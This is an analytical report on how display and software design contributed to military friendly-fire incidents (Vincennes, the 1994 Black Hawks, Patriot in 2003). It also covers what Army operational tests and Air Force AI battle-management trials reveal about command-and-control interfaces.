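Accident investigations examine fatal mistakes by trained crews, whereas participants in an experiment who miss a threat only lose points. American forces shot down an airliner in 1988, two of their own helicopters in 1994 and two coalition jets in 2003. The operators' displays were only part of the cause each time, and none of the systems used modern machine learning.

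### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty could compare what the system held with what the crew remembered. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) gives this sequence:

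| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | – | The ship's radar detects the airliner |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military identification code, and another labels the track "F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire, and the warnings continue |
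| 06:53:45 | about 15 | about 11,000 ft | Shortly afterwards, the captain begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 | about 12,400 ft | The captain gives the order to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The captain of the Vincennes had known of a possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Only 20 to 30 seconds earlier, he had received the first report that the airliner was descending, although it was climbing the whole time. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

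The captain and his senior officers got their main picture of the situation from four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed each track's identity, position, course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text panel at each console, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The omission was serious because Fogarty's team considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was harmless. The captain did not usually read his own panel and relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to do so.

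The equipment also contributed to the F-14 label. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio and reads the code that comes back. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the IFF read-out kept accepting replies from the area around the airfield, which the Iranian air force also used. The read-out probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The main computer never attached that code to the airliner, but the label on the large screen did not show how weak the evidence was.

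The map was also misleading because it showed the airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide at that point. Flight 655 was less than three and a half miles from the centre, but the captain counted this as evidence against its being an airliner because the airliners he had seen before kept to the centre line. A shaded band would have made it obvious that the aircraft was inside the airway.

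### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress may have played a major part in the false reports. The most insistent reports came from the tactical information coordinator, who was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to that belief, a process they called "scenario fulfillment".

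The investigators also suggested, more simply, that he had read out the range and others took it for the altitude, or that he had confused the two himself. In the last minute the range fell from 15 miles to 10 while the altitude rose from 11,000 feet to 13,000. Someone who heard "eleven", then "ten", over a busy voice circuit could easily have thought the aircraft was descending. That would be an operator's error, but a small arrow beside the altitude would make it much less likely.

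A later explanation is that the captain received data on the wrong aircraft because a track number had been reused. Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The captain asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same possibility using data from the official investigation.

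Fogarty's team ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. But an operator could still have queried the old number, 4474. The team's timeline shows an operator selecting 4474 at about 06:52, when it was assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the target's speed as about 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380.

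The match in speed gives the theory some support, but two details count against it. The other aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator selected it, well above the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered. The number 4474 also disappeared from the system about 40 seconds later, apparently before the coordinator's repeated reports began. The changed number may have started the belief in a descent, but it does not explain everything. Either way, software that reassigns a track number should show the old number beside the new one for a while.

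### Would a better screen have saved Flight 655?

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He criticised the captain's air-warfare adviser for passing on the report without checking the panel in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered any warnings and could have attacked from either height.

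But Crowe also wanted designers to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and to place vital data so that a commander did not have to look back and forth between displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy later ran a programme to improve its displays.

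Crist's view of the altitude report seems closer to the truth. The captain had declined to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of an F-14, so he was still weighing evidence. If the main screen had shown a climbing aircraft with no confirmed identity, he might well have waited longer. But his own display was set to show the gunboat battle, and he might not have looked at the main screen. A better screen would have given the airliner a real chance of surviving, but there is too little evidence to call its survival probable.

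The shootdown also has strong explanations other than the interface. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and the rules of engagement allowed the captain to fire first. The airliner took off 27 minutes late and flew towards a gun battle that the control tower had not warned its crew about. Busy voice circuits made it hard to pass on information.

The lack of reply to the warnings was also ambiguous. The crew took it as a sign of hostility, but a pilot who had never received the warnings would not have replied either. The pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control. If he was, he heard warnings addressed to an "unidentified aircraft" on a certain course and speed, and may not have realised that they were meant for him. Fogarty's team recommended that ships include the aircraft's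 transponder code in their warnings, because a pilot would recognise it.

### The Black Hawks, 1994

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An AWACS, a radar aircraft carrying a team of controllers, was responsible for tracking both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe how the helicopters came and went on its screens:

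1. The helicopters entered the zone and checked in with the AWACS, where an officer labelled their track. They landed at the town of Zakhu, and their radar and IFF returns faded.
2. Thirty minutes later they reported taking off for Irbil, deep inside the zone, and a controller began tracking them again.
3. The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters had first entered. At that point the helicopters flew into mountains and their returns faded again. The computer kept moving the track at its last known speed and direction, but without the letter H that marked it as a helicopter.
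4. The H came back just before the F-15s attacked.

At his court martial, which acquitted him, the officer in charge of the controllers said the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed because their symbol was no longer attached to a live signal, so they dropped it. The AWACS was also sending its picture to commanders on the ground, and he did not want to show them a guessed position. He thought suspending the symbol was no better, for the same reason.

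His concern was reasonable, but deleting the symbol made the picture less accurate, because the airspace then looked empty. A faded symbol at the last known position, with the time since the last contact, would have shown both the helicopters and the uncertainty about where they were. The dimmed aircraft in St John and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, since users could still check them.

Leveson and colleagues also report that another officer noticed a helicopter symbol that was not attached to any track and put an arrow on the senior officer's screen to ask about it. The senior officer did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. This account comes from a secondary analysis. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, summarises the official findings, including mistakes by the AWACS crew, but does not mention an arrow.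 The account is plausible but needs confirmation from the original record. It also doesn't establish whether the senior officer missed the arrow or saw it and did nothing. In either case, a question about a missing friendly aircraft should stay on the screen until someone answers it or passes it to someone else.

When the lead F-15 pilot queried the helicopters with one type of IFF code, his screen showed a friendly reply for the first second and none for the next four or five. He checked again, got no reply and went in for a visual inspection. The momentary friendly reply did not stop the attack, whereas the Vincennes crew let one momentary military reply outweigh the evidence that followed. A short history of the replies might have helped in both cases by letting operators see that the readings were inconsistent.

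### Would a better screen have saved the Black Hawks?

A symbol for the helicopters that never disappeared from the AWACS controllers' screens would probably not have prevented the Black Hawk shootdown by itself. It would have given the controllers a better reason to speak up earlier, but someone still had to warn the pilots before they fired. The lead fighter pilot twice told the AWACS about his radar contact. The first time, the controllers said they had nothing there. The second time, a controller confirmed radar returns at that spot but did not suggest that they might be friendly. According to GAO, the AWACS had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contact.

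An alert might have worked better. When a fighter reports an unknown contact, software could compare the contact's position with the last known positions of friendly aircraft and warn the controller if any are close to it. The software would need the helicopters' last position, which is another reason not to delete it.

One Air Force official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. The F-15 pilots did not know that the helicopters were flying that day. The fighters and helicopters were on different radio frequencies, and the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Each F-15 made only one pass, at a speed and distance that made its pilot unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The pilots had trained with pictures, taken from the ground, of Black Hawks without the extra fuel tanks that these two carried. When the lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm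 that the helicopters were Iraqi, the wingman replied "tally two". The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters.

The AWACS crew were working together for the first time. The controller for the no-fly zone did not know that the helicopters were in it, because crews normally left helicopters with a different controller. That practice had caused no trouble while helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone.

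The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the IFF failure on the helicopters' use of the wrong code. GAO found this conclusion mistaken, because a later Air Force analysis indicated that the fighters should have received replies to some of their queries whatever code the helicopters used. Nobody has fully explained why they received none.

As immediate remedies, commanders tightened the rules for attacking helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times in the daily flying orders, fitted radios that could reach the fighters and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades. If the F-15 pilots had received the flight times, they would have had good reason to suspect that the helicopters were American, whatever was on the AWACS screens.

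### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. These labels were decisive because the batteries were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but had no assigned role against aircraft.

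Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were some 60 batteries, so the Board estimated that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. They wrongly fired on friendly aircraft twice, an error rate of about one in a million or less. But real threats were so rare that those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets in these figures.

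The Board found that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were a poor match for this war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have no time to consider each target. The system therefore ran largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust it. A false "missile" label is also harder for a crew to question, because they will think they have very little time to check it.

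Unlike the Vincennes investigation, the Board's public summary does not describe what the crews saw or how many seconds they had to decide, and the full report is classified. A useful display would have shown the speed, height and path that led the software to label the object a missile, and how narrowly it met that definition. This would have helped only if the crew had the time, authority and training to reject that label. The Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training together. The Army later retrained its crews.

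A new screen alone would therefore probably not have saved the three men. Fixing the military IFF system looks like a stronger remedy, as do the safe corridors the Board recommended for returning aircraft. The IFF system performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Poor connections made things worse, because a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters. Without information from other radars, a better display would have shown little more. The Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

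### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Because of hindsight bias, people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. A reader of the Vincennes report knows from the first page that the aircraft was an airliner, so its climb stands out and the evidence for an attack looks weak. The captain had more than a dozen reasons to think the aircraft hostile, and several of them were true. One way to reduce the bias would be to replay the recorded data to crews who do not know the outcome, give half of them an altitude arrow on the main screen, and count how many fire.

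The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet before or during the attack. Fogarty's team traced one such memory to the airliner's actual altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. Crowe's first public account put the aircraft at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. All of this was wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* explained. Without the tapes, these errors might have been accepted as fact.

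There is less recorded evidence for the Black Hawks because the lead F-15 pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit recorder. Leveson and colleagues point out that the pilots' explanations also changed significantly within a week, and by then the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The investigators also had a stake in the findings, since armed forces were judging their own people and equipment.

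The larger problem is that accident investigations have no comparison group. In the month before the Vincennes disaster, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Aircraft in the operation over northern Iraq had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident before the Black Hawks were shot down. Crews presumably used much the same displays on days when nothing went wrong. If nearly every crew has a poor display, nearly every accident will involve one, whether or not the display contributed. To measure how much a display adds to the risk, researchers would need to count safe and fatal encounters under both the old design and a better one.

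The closest thing to a comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because he saw that it was high and would not pass close to his ship. The Naval History and Heritage Command says he did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had a better picture. But unlike Vincennes, Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not heading for it, so the different judgement cannot be attributed to the screens.

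Each accident involved so many mistakes that any one of dozens of changes might have prevented the deaths. A better screen could have saved people even if the screen was not the main cause. Accident reports are therefore useful for finding dangerous designs that nobody had thought to test, but they are poor at showing how much each one matters.

### From fixed rules to machine learning

Of the three, Patriot is most like an AI-enabled C2 system, because its software assigned the label and the crews largely accepted it. A machine-learning classifier in the same role would also encounter far more friendly aircraft than real threats.

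On Vincennes, by contrast, the computer's data were right but the crew reached the wrong conclusion. Fogarty's team thought that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. A modern system that tracked altitude over time could have shown within seconds that the report of a descent was wrong. But it might also have treated the "F-14" label as a fact because a trusted operator had entered it. Software that combines sensor data with human reports needs to keep the two distinct, so that the crew does not mistake one person's early guess for an independent assessment by the software.

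On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser accepted a short spoken report because he trusted the people who gave it, although the number that disproved it was on his console. A language model's written summary that an aircraft is descending could mislead a busy officer in the same way. Showing the last minute of recorded altitude beside the claim would let the officer check it without turning to another display.

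## Operational tests of Army command software

In an operational test, an ordinary unit uses a new system on realistic missions while testers record what happens. Unlike accident investigations, these tests also cover days when nothing goes badly wrong. None of the three US Army systems below depended on modern AI, but an AI-enabled C2 system also needs accurate tracks, a shared map, alerts and messages. The tests show what operators do when these are faulty.

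### How the Pentagon judges a system

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), checks whether new systems work when their intended users operate them. For Army systems, the Army Test and Evaluation Command conducts the testing, while DOT&E approves the plan, observes the test and writes its own report. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires testers to use trained operators, a version of the system like the one units will receive, and realistic conditions, including cyber attack and jamming where relevant.

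DOT&E then judges whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable. Under the standard definition in AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Operational Effectiveness & Suitability*, a system is effective if representative users can accomplish their missions with it in the planned conditions of use. It is suitable if units can operate it and keep it working, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training and usability. It is survivable if it withstands attack, which for command software mainly means cyber attack. A badly designed screen can therefore count against a system's effectiveness or its suitability, and DOT&E can call a system effective even if soldiers find it hard to use.

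Testers measure usability and workload largely by asking operators. In DOT&E's *Survey Pre Testing and Administration in OTE* (2017), the director encouraged testers to use the NASA-TLX and the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on how easy a system is to use. DOT&E's *Survey Design and Administration* recommends surveys to supplement objective data, or where objective measurement is not feasible. It also warns that interviews and focus groups are better for finding unexpected problems. But according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), surveys are "often the only means" to evaluate usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. That is true of frustration, but software can record how long an operator takes to notice a threat. The laboratory experiments suggest that such records are better evidence about a screen than its users' opinions.

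### Joint Battle Command-Platform: 930 false calls for help

Joint Battle Command-Platform (JBC-P) is a map and messaging system for vehicles and command posts. It succeeded FBCB2, which the SHIELD experiments simulated. In May 2014 an armoured brigade and a Marine battalion used a new version, Build 6.0, for 12 days in the deserts of Texas and New Mexico. The brigade had 282 JBC-P systems, and testers recorded the data passing through 63 of them. DOT&E's *Joint Battle Command* (2015) rated Build 6.0 not effective, not suitable and not survivable. DOT&E had rated the previous version effective a year earlier, so the upgrade had made the system worse.

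The most obvious fault was in the Mayday message, which a soldier sends when a unit needs help immediately. Testers counted 930 Maydays, all of them false. JBC-P computers had generated them without their operators' knowledge. Soldiers who received one couldn't tell whether it was real, so they had to contact the apparent sender each time. The messages also put up to 50 false icons on the map at once, which hid valid information until somebody cleared them.

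The Army tried two software patches. One was meant to make false Maydays less frequent, and the other required two steps to send a Mayday, in case soldiers were hitting the button by accident. Soldiers still received false Maydays in a second exercise that autumn, so accidental presses were probably not the main cause. A higher alert threshold would not have helped either, because the software was sending Maydays with no evidence of an emergency, rather than misjudging weak evidence.

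JBC-P also missed its targets for delivering messages on time:

| Type of message | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maydays and medical evacuation requests | 95% within 15 seconds | 81.9% |
| Reports, including free text | 90% within 30 seconds | 88.3% |
| Plans and orders | 90% within 15 minutes | 88.0% |
| Threat warnings to nearby systems | 75% within 15 seconds | 40.9% on first transmission |

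Of the 961 messages in the first row, 930 were the false Maydays, so the row's poor result mostly reflects how well the network delivered false alarms. Better delivery would have put more of them on soldiers' screens. The other 31 were medical evacuation requests, and 29 of those arrived in time. Reports and plans missed their targets by about two percentage points, and the shortfall for plans could be due to chance because there were only 167 of them. DOT&E found that late messages did not reduce the units' mission effectiveness, because the units had other ways to communicate and the network resent messages. Its overall finding that JBC-P was "not effective" at sending and receiving command messages seems too harsh for reports and plans. The rates, like machine receipts, show only whether a message arrived, not whether anyone read it.

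The threat warnings were a much more serious failure. When a soldier reports a hazard, JBC-P is supposed to warn every other system within a "danger zone", which extends 10 kilometres from a roadside bomb and 40 from artillery. Relaying warnings through other JBC-P computers raised the share delivered from 40.9 to 68.1 per cent, but took up to 15 seconds longer. Reaching 75 per cent took 12 to 15 minutes. DOT&E pointed out that this delay might be acceptable for a damaged bridge 40 kilometres away, but not for a bomb within 5. In that time, a vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 8 to 10 kilometres, most or all of the way from the edge of the zone to the bomb. The previous version had met the requirement, but the Army had changed how the system distributed warnings to reach more people sooner.

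Soldiers who did receive the warnings got too many of them. The danger zones were so large that, over time, soldiers "tuned them out". Routine spot reports disappeared from the map after 12 hours, but icons for bombs and damaged bridges stayed until somebody deleted them. The map filled with old icons, which soldiers ignored because they assumed the information was out of date.

This looks like alert fatigue, and it developed among trained soldiers in the field within days. The laboratory experiments on alerts were too short to produce it. But DOT&E did not report how many warnings each crew received or how many current warnings they ignored. Some of the soldiers' behaviour was also reasonable, since many of the icons were old. Smaller danger zones might have helped. Halving the radius cuts the area by three-quarters, so if vehicles are evenly spread, each warning reaches only a quarter as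 many crews, those closest to the hazard. Fading each icon as it aged would have helped soldiers tell new hazards from old ones. DOT&E recommended changes to the software and a standard procedure, with training, for managing information about the enemy.

### Why soldiers stopped trusting the map

JBC-P also showed friendly units in the wrong places. Some "ghost" icons showed vehicles as far away when soldiers could see those vehicles beside them. Other icons moved across the screen at up to 200 kilometres an hour, including those of command posts, even though a command post's JBC-P sets are switched off and packed as cargo when it moves.

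JBC-P exceeded its requirement for showing friendly positions. 87 per cent of position reports between moving vehicles less than 5 kilometres apart arrived within eight seconds, against a requirement of 75 per cent. The requirement mainly concerned speed of delivery, so a system could meet it while reporting wrong positions.

Impossible speeds were rare, appearing in 2.3 per cent of reports from command posts and about 0.1 per cent of reports from vehicles, but they did a lot of damage to soldiers' confidence. A headquarters travelling at 200 kilometres an hour is obviously an error, but a ghost icon looks exactly like a correct one. A soldier who has found one ghost has reason to doubt every icon that he or she can't check by looking out of the vehicle. Soldiers began to confirm friendly positions by radio or by JBC-P's own chat. After the Army tried to fix the racing icons, soldiers in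 the autumn exercise found icons lagging 30 minutes to an hour behind the units. A further patch cut the lag to two or three minutes but delayed images and graphics.

Despite these problems, the units accomplished all nine missions that a panel of military experts assessed. The panel rated JBC-P's contribution as limited in eight missions and none in the ninth, and most of its benefit came from chat. Mission success is therefore a poor measure of an interface when soldiers can work around its faults. Checking a Mayday by radio takes time from a soldier's other tasks, though DOT&E did not report how much. Radio checks would also fail if an enemy jammed the radios.

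### Command Post Computing Environment: better software and an easier test

The Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE) runs on servers in headquarters from battalion to corps. It gives commanders and staff a common operational picture, messaging and planning tools. It replaced several older systems that did these jobs separately. The Army tested it in 2018 and again, after improvements, in 2021.

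| | November 2018 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Part of a division headquarters and an airborne brigade | Parts of an infantry division, with allied partners |
| Setting | Field missions against an opposing force with electronic warfare and cyber capabilities | Command post exercise |
| Effective | No | Yes |
| Suitable | No | No |
| Survivable | No | Yes |

In 2018, soldiers liked the idea of CPCE but thought it needed more development. DOT&E reported that soldiers found simple tasks such as chat intuitive but complex ones, such as grouping units or preparing missions, cumbersome. Recorded data confirmed that information important to the mission arrived late and was wrong. Soldiers sometimes lost individual functions or the whole system, and they used other methods for parts of their operations. The Army still approved a conditional release in July 2019 to two divisions, two brigades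 and the units in a forthcoming exercise.

By 2021 the staff could share a single picture of the battlefield and exchange information with allies more easily. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment (CPCE)* reports that the new version corrected faults in the old one and improved situation awareness. The new version also had much better cyber defences when trained specialists protected it.

The 2021 test was less demanding, however. All the headquarters had their servers in one place, and a fibre-optic network connected them instead of the radios and satellite links they would use in war. Late data was one of the main complaints in 2018, and a fast, stable network would make that fault much less likely to appear. The software surely improved, but the change from "not effective" to "effective" can't all be credited to that.

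CPCE was still not suitable in 2021 because of problems with reliability, training and usability. Staff planning the next operation could not share their plans with the staff running the current one, and sharing between servers was difficult. When staffs could not use CPCE for a task, they went back to older methods, such as gathering round a paper map. Paper maps need no server or login, and everyone at the table sees the same marks, but a plan on paper does not reach the other headquarters that rely on CPCE. The shared picture is then incomplete while part of the staff works on a difficult task.

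Training was part of the cause. Soldiers had learned the basic functions but not how to work together in CPCE, and the Army had dropped a collaborative staff exercise that had been part of training for the earlier version. The soldiers who maintained the servers had no formal course and learned by watching contractors. It is therefore hard to say how much a simpler interface would have reduced staffs' use of paper. Sharing a plan between servers was possible but difficult, and better training might have been enough to overcome that, though it would not have helped with plans that the software could not share at all.

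In January 2022 the Army approved CPCE for release anyway, and DOT&E reported that the programme had begun a plan to correct the faults. Little independent evidence has appeared since then on whether the plan worked. In October 2023 the Army began releasing software in smaller, more frequent updates and limited the next operational test to cyber security. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* reports that this test, held in early 2024, found the new version as resistant to attack as the old one. The test took place during a unit's training exercise, which had priority over the testers' objectives, and it did not support a new verdict on effectiveness or suitability.

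CPCE had no tests in fiscal 2025. DOT&E removed it from its oversight list in July 2025, saying that the testing needed for full-release decisions was complete, and the last version was due to move into maintenance in fiscal 2026. DOT&E's most recent assessment of its usability therefore dates from 2021, and the Army has since begun trying out successor software.

### IBCS: one aircraft, several tracks

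The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS) connects Patriot and other Army radars and launchers so crews can work from a single air picture. Of the three systems, it most resembles an AI-enabled C2 system because it automatically merges data from several sensors and operators have to judge the result.

Contractors had used the system to defeat missile threats in two trials in 2015. Soldiers had a much harder time in a test from March to May 2016. The Army went ahead with that test even though DOT&E had warned that the system was not ready. It had 32 serious software problems and was running for only 6 to 8 hours between failures that stopped it, when the standard for starting the test was 31 hours.

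During most of the long-running part of the test, workstations showed several false tracks when only one target aircraft was flying, and operators often struggled to find the real one. The system also had trouble with duplicate tracks when it exchanged data with other forces over Link 16. Extra tracks are worse than ordinary clutter because each one might be a threat. A better layout would help only a little, since the operator would still have to work out which symbols stood for real aircraft. AI could make the problem worse by identifying every false track with high confidence and including it in a ranked list of threats.

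Workstations also slowed down and froze, and the median repair took about 13 minutes, longer than the seven minutes the aircraft in the earlier example would have taken to reach the destroyer. IBCS had a 6 per cent chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped it, against a requirement of 90 per cent. If such failures happen at a constant rate, IBCS had roughly one every 26 hours, while the requirement allows about one every four weeks.

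Training was also poor, and 40 per cent of operators cited this in surveys. Manuals were incomplete or inadequate. Because the software was unfinished and operators lacked training, DOT&E could assess only basic air defence missions. Soldiers also could not coordinate effectively with the people who had authority to identify and engage targets. In August 2016 the Pentagon postponed the next major decision on the programme until the contractor had fixed the software.

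The programme later recovered enough for the Army to consider full production, and in March 2023 DOT&E completed a classified report to inform that decision. A further test began late, in June 2025, because the simulations meant to provide realistic threats did not work properly. DOT&E expected testing to continue into early 2026 and planned another classified report. A decade of development may well have removed the false tracks, but the public reports don't give enough detail to tell. The 2016 findings are good evidence of what can go wrong when software merges data from several sensors, but they may not apply to the IBCS that crews use today.

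### Separating the screen from everything else

These tests have an advantage over the laboratory experiments because the users were soldiers and Marines doing their own jobs, in whole units and under something like the pressure of a campaign. The tests showed that people stop believing a map after seeing their neighbour in the wrong place on it, which an experiment with students at desks would not have revealed.

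A weakness of these tests is that several problems occurred at once, making their effects hard to separate. In the JBC-P test, the same soldiers encountered false Maydays, ghost icons, late warnings, inaccurate grid lines, maps that froze when they zoomed, and encryption devices that failed. They had also had too little time to practise as a unit. DOT&E found that the soldiers lost confidence in the system, and focus groups named false Maydays and ghost icons as reasons, but the test could not show how much confidence would have returned if the Army had fixed only the Maydays. Testers could have measured this by giving some companies a version with the Mayday function switched off.

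DOT&E encourages testers to use standard questionnaires, but its JBC-P report and its public summaries on CPCE and IBCS also leave out workload and usability scores, the measurements that would be most useful to a designer. Readers therefore cannot use them to check whether CPCE became easier to use between 2018 and 2021, or to compare it with another system. Of the three systems, only JBC-P has a long public report, and its findings on survivability are in a classified annex. The CPCE summaries are a few pages each.

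Evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same test. After the 2018 CPCE trial, DOT&E relied far more than the Army did on automatically recorded data, and assessed many areas that the Army did not. The two met 15 times to discuss the findings before the Army's decision. A single evaluator might have found fewer of the software's faults.

### A smaller test office

That second evaluator now has far fewer staff. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut its workforce and eliminate any work that was duplicative or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. According to GAO's accompanying figures, authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group fell from 19 positions to 4, then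 rose to 5. For several reasons, the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, which they thought increased the risk that troops would receive systems with undocumented faults. A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff's concern is plausible, because finding that all 930 Maydays were false required recorded data, interviews with soldiers and someone with the time to compare them. However, GAO did not identify a particular system that had reached troops with undocumented faults, and staff whose office has just lost half its posts have an obvious interest in saying that the cuts are dangerous.

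The cuts came as the office was preparing for more AI-enabled systems. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* lists a separate manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems among its new rules, and DOT&E has indicated it may keep AI-enabled programmes under oversight until its updated test process is proven. But it can do that only for programmes on its oversight list, and many new systems now take a faster route to the field, the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational testing.

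## Air Force trials of AI battle-management tools

The US Air Force has been trying AI planning tools with crews while developers are still writing the software. Operational testers usually see a system much later, when changing it is expensive. Since April 2025, the Air Force has run these trials in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. Most of the operators are air battle managers, who monitor the air picture and direct aircraft. The sprints are closer to AI-enabled C2 than the tests of JBC-P or IBCS, since the operators used new AI tools built for their own job. However, the Air Force has announced headline results without the underlying data.

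The sprints follow an Air Force model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) explains. Each sprint in 2025 covered one decision. In April, the software recommended an action to take on an object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. In July, it ranked the weapons and other systems that could deal with a target. In September, it produced whole plans, known as courses of action, that included the route, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft.

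Four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools for the April sprint, and six companies and a military team built them for each of the next two sprints. American and Canadian crews took part in April, and British operators joined them in September. Developers first watched crews work through a scenario with their usual tools, then wrote software and revised it between practice runs. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes developers sitting beside the operators during 45-minute runs in July and changing their tools in response to comments.

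In May 2026 a combined sprint linked all three decisions, so one company's recommendation became the next company's input. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software, and US Space Force members joined the crews for the first time.

### What the Air Force reported

| Sprint | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Average decision time of crews with software fell seven-fold | Software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone | Software's errors "on par" with people's |
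| July 2025 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | Accuracy on par with people's; about 70% valid for one tool |
| September 2025 | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | No figure | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people |
| May 2026 | One captain's estimate: five or six tasks in the time of one | "Remarkable increase" in the second week | No figure |

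The seven-fold figure is the most useful of these because it covers the crew and the software together. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the sprints at the time. The other figures from April describe the software's output. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working without it and produced three times as many valid solutions, or less than 1.5 times as many per problem.

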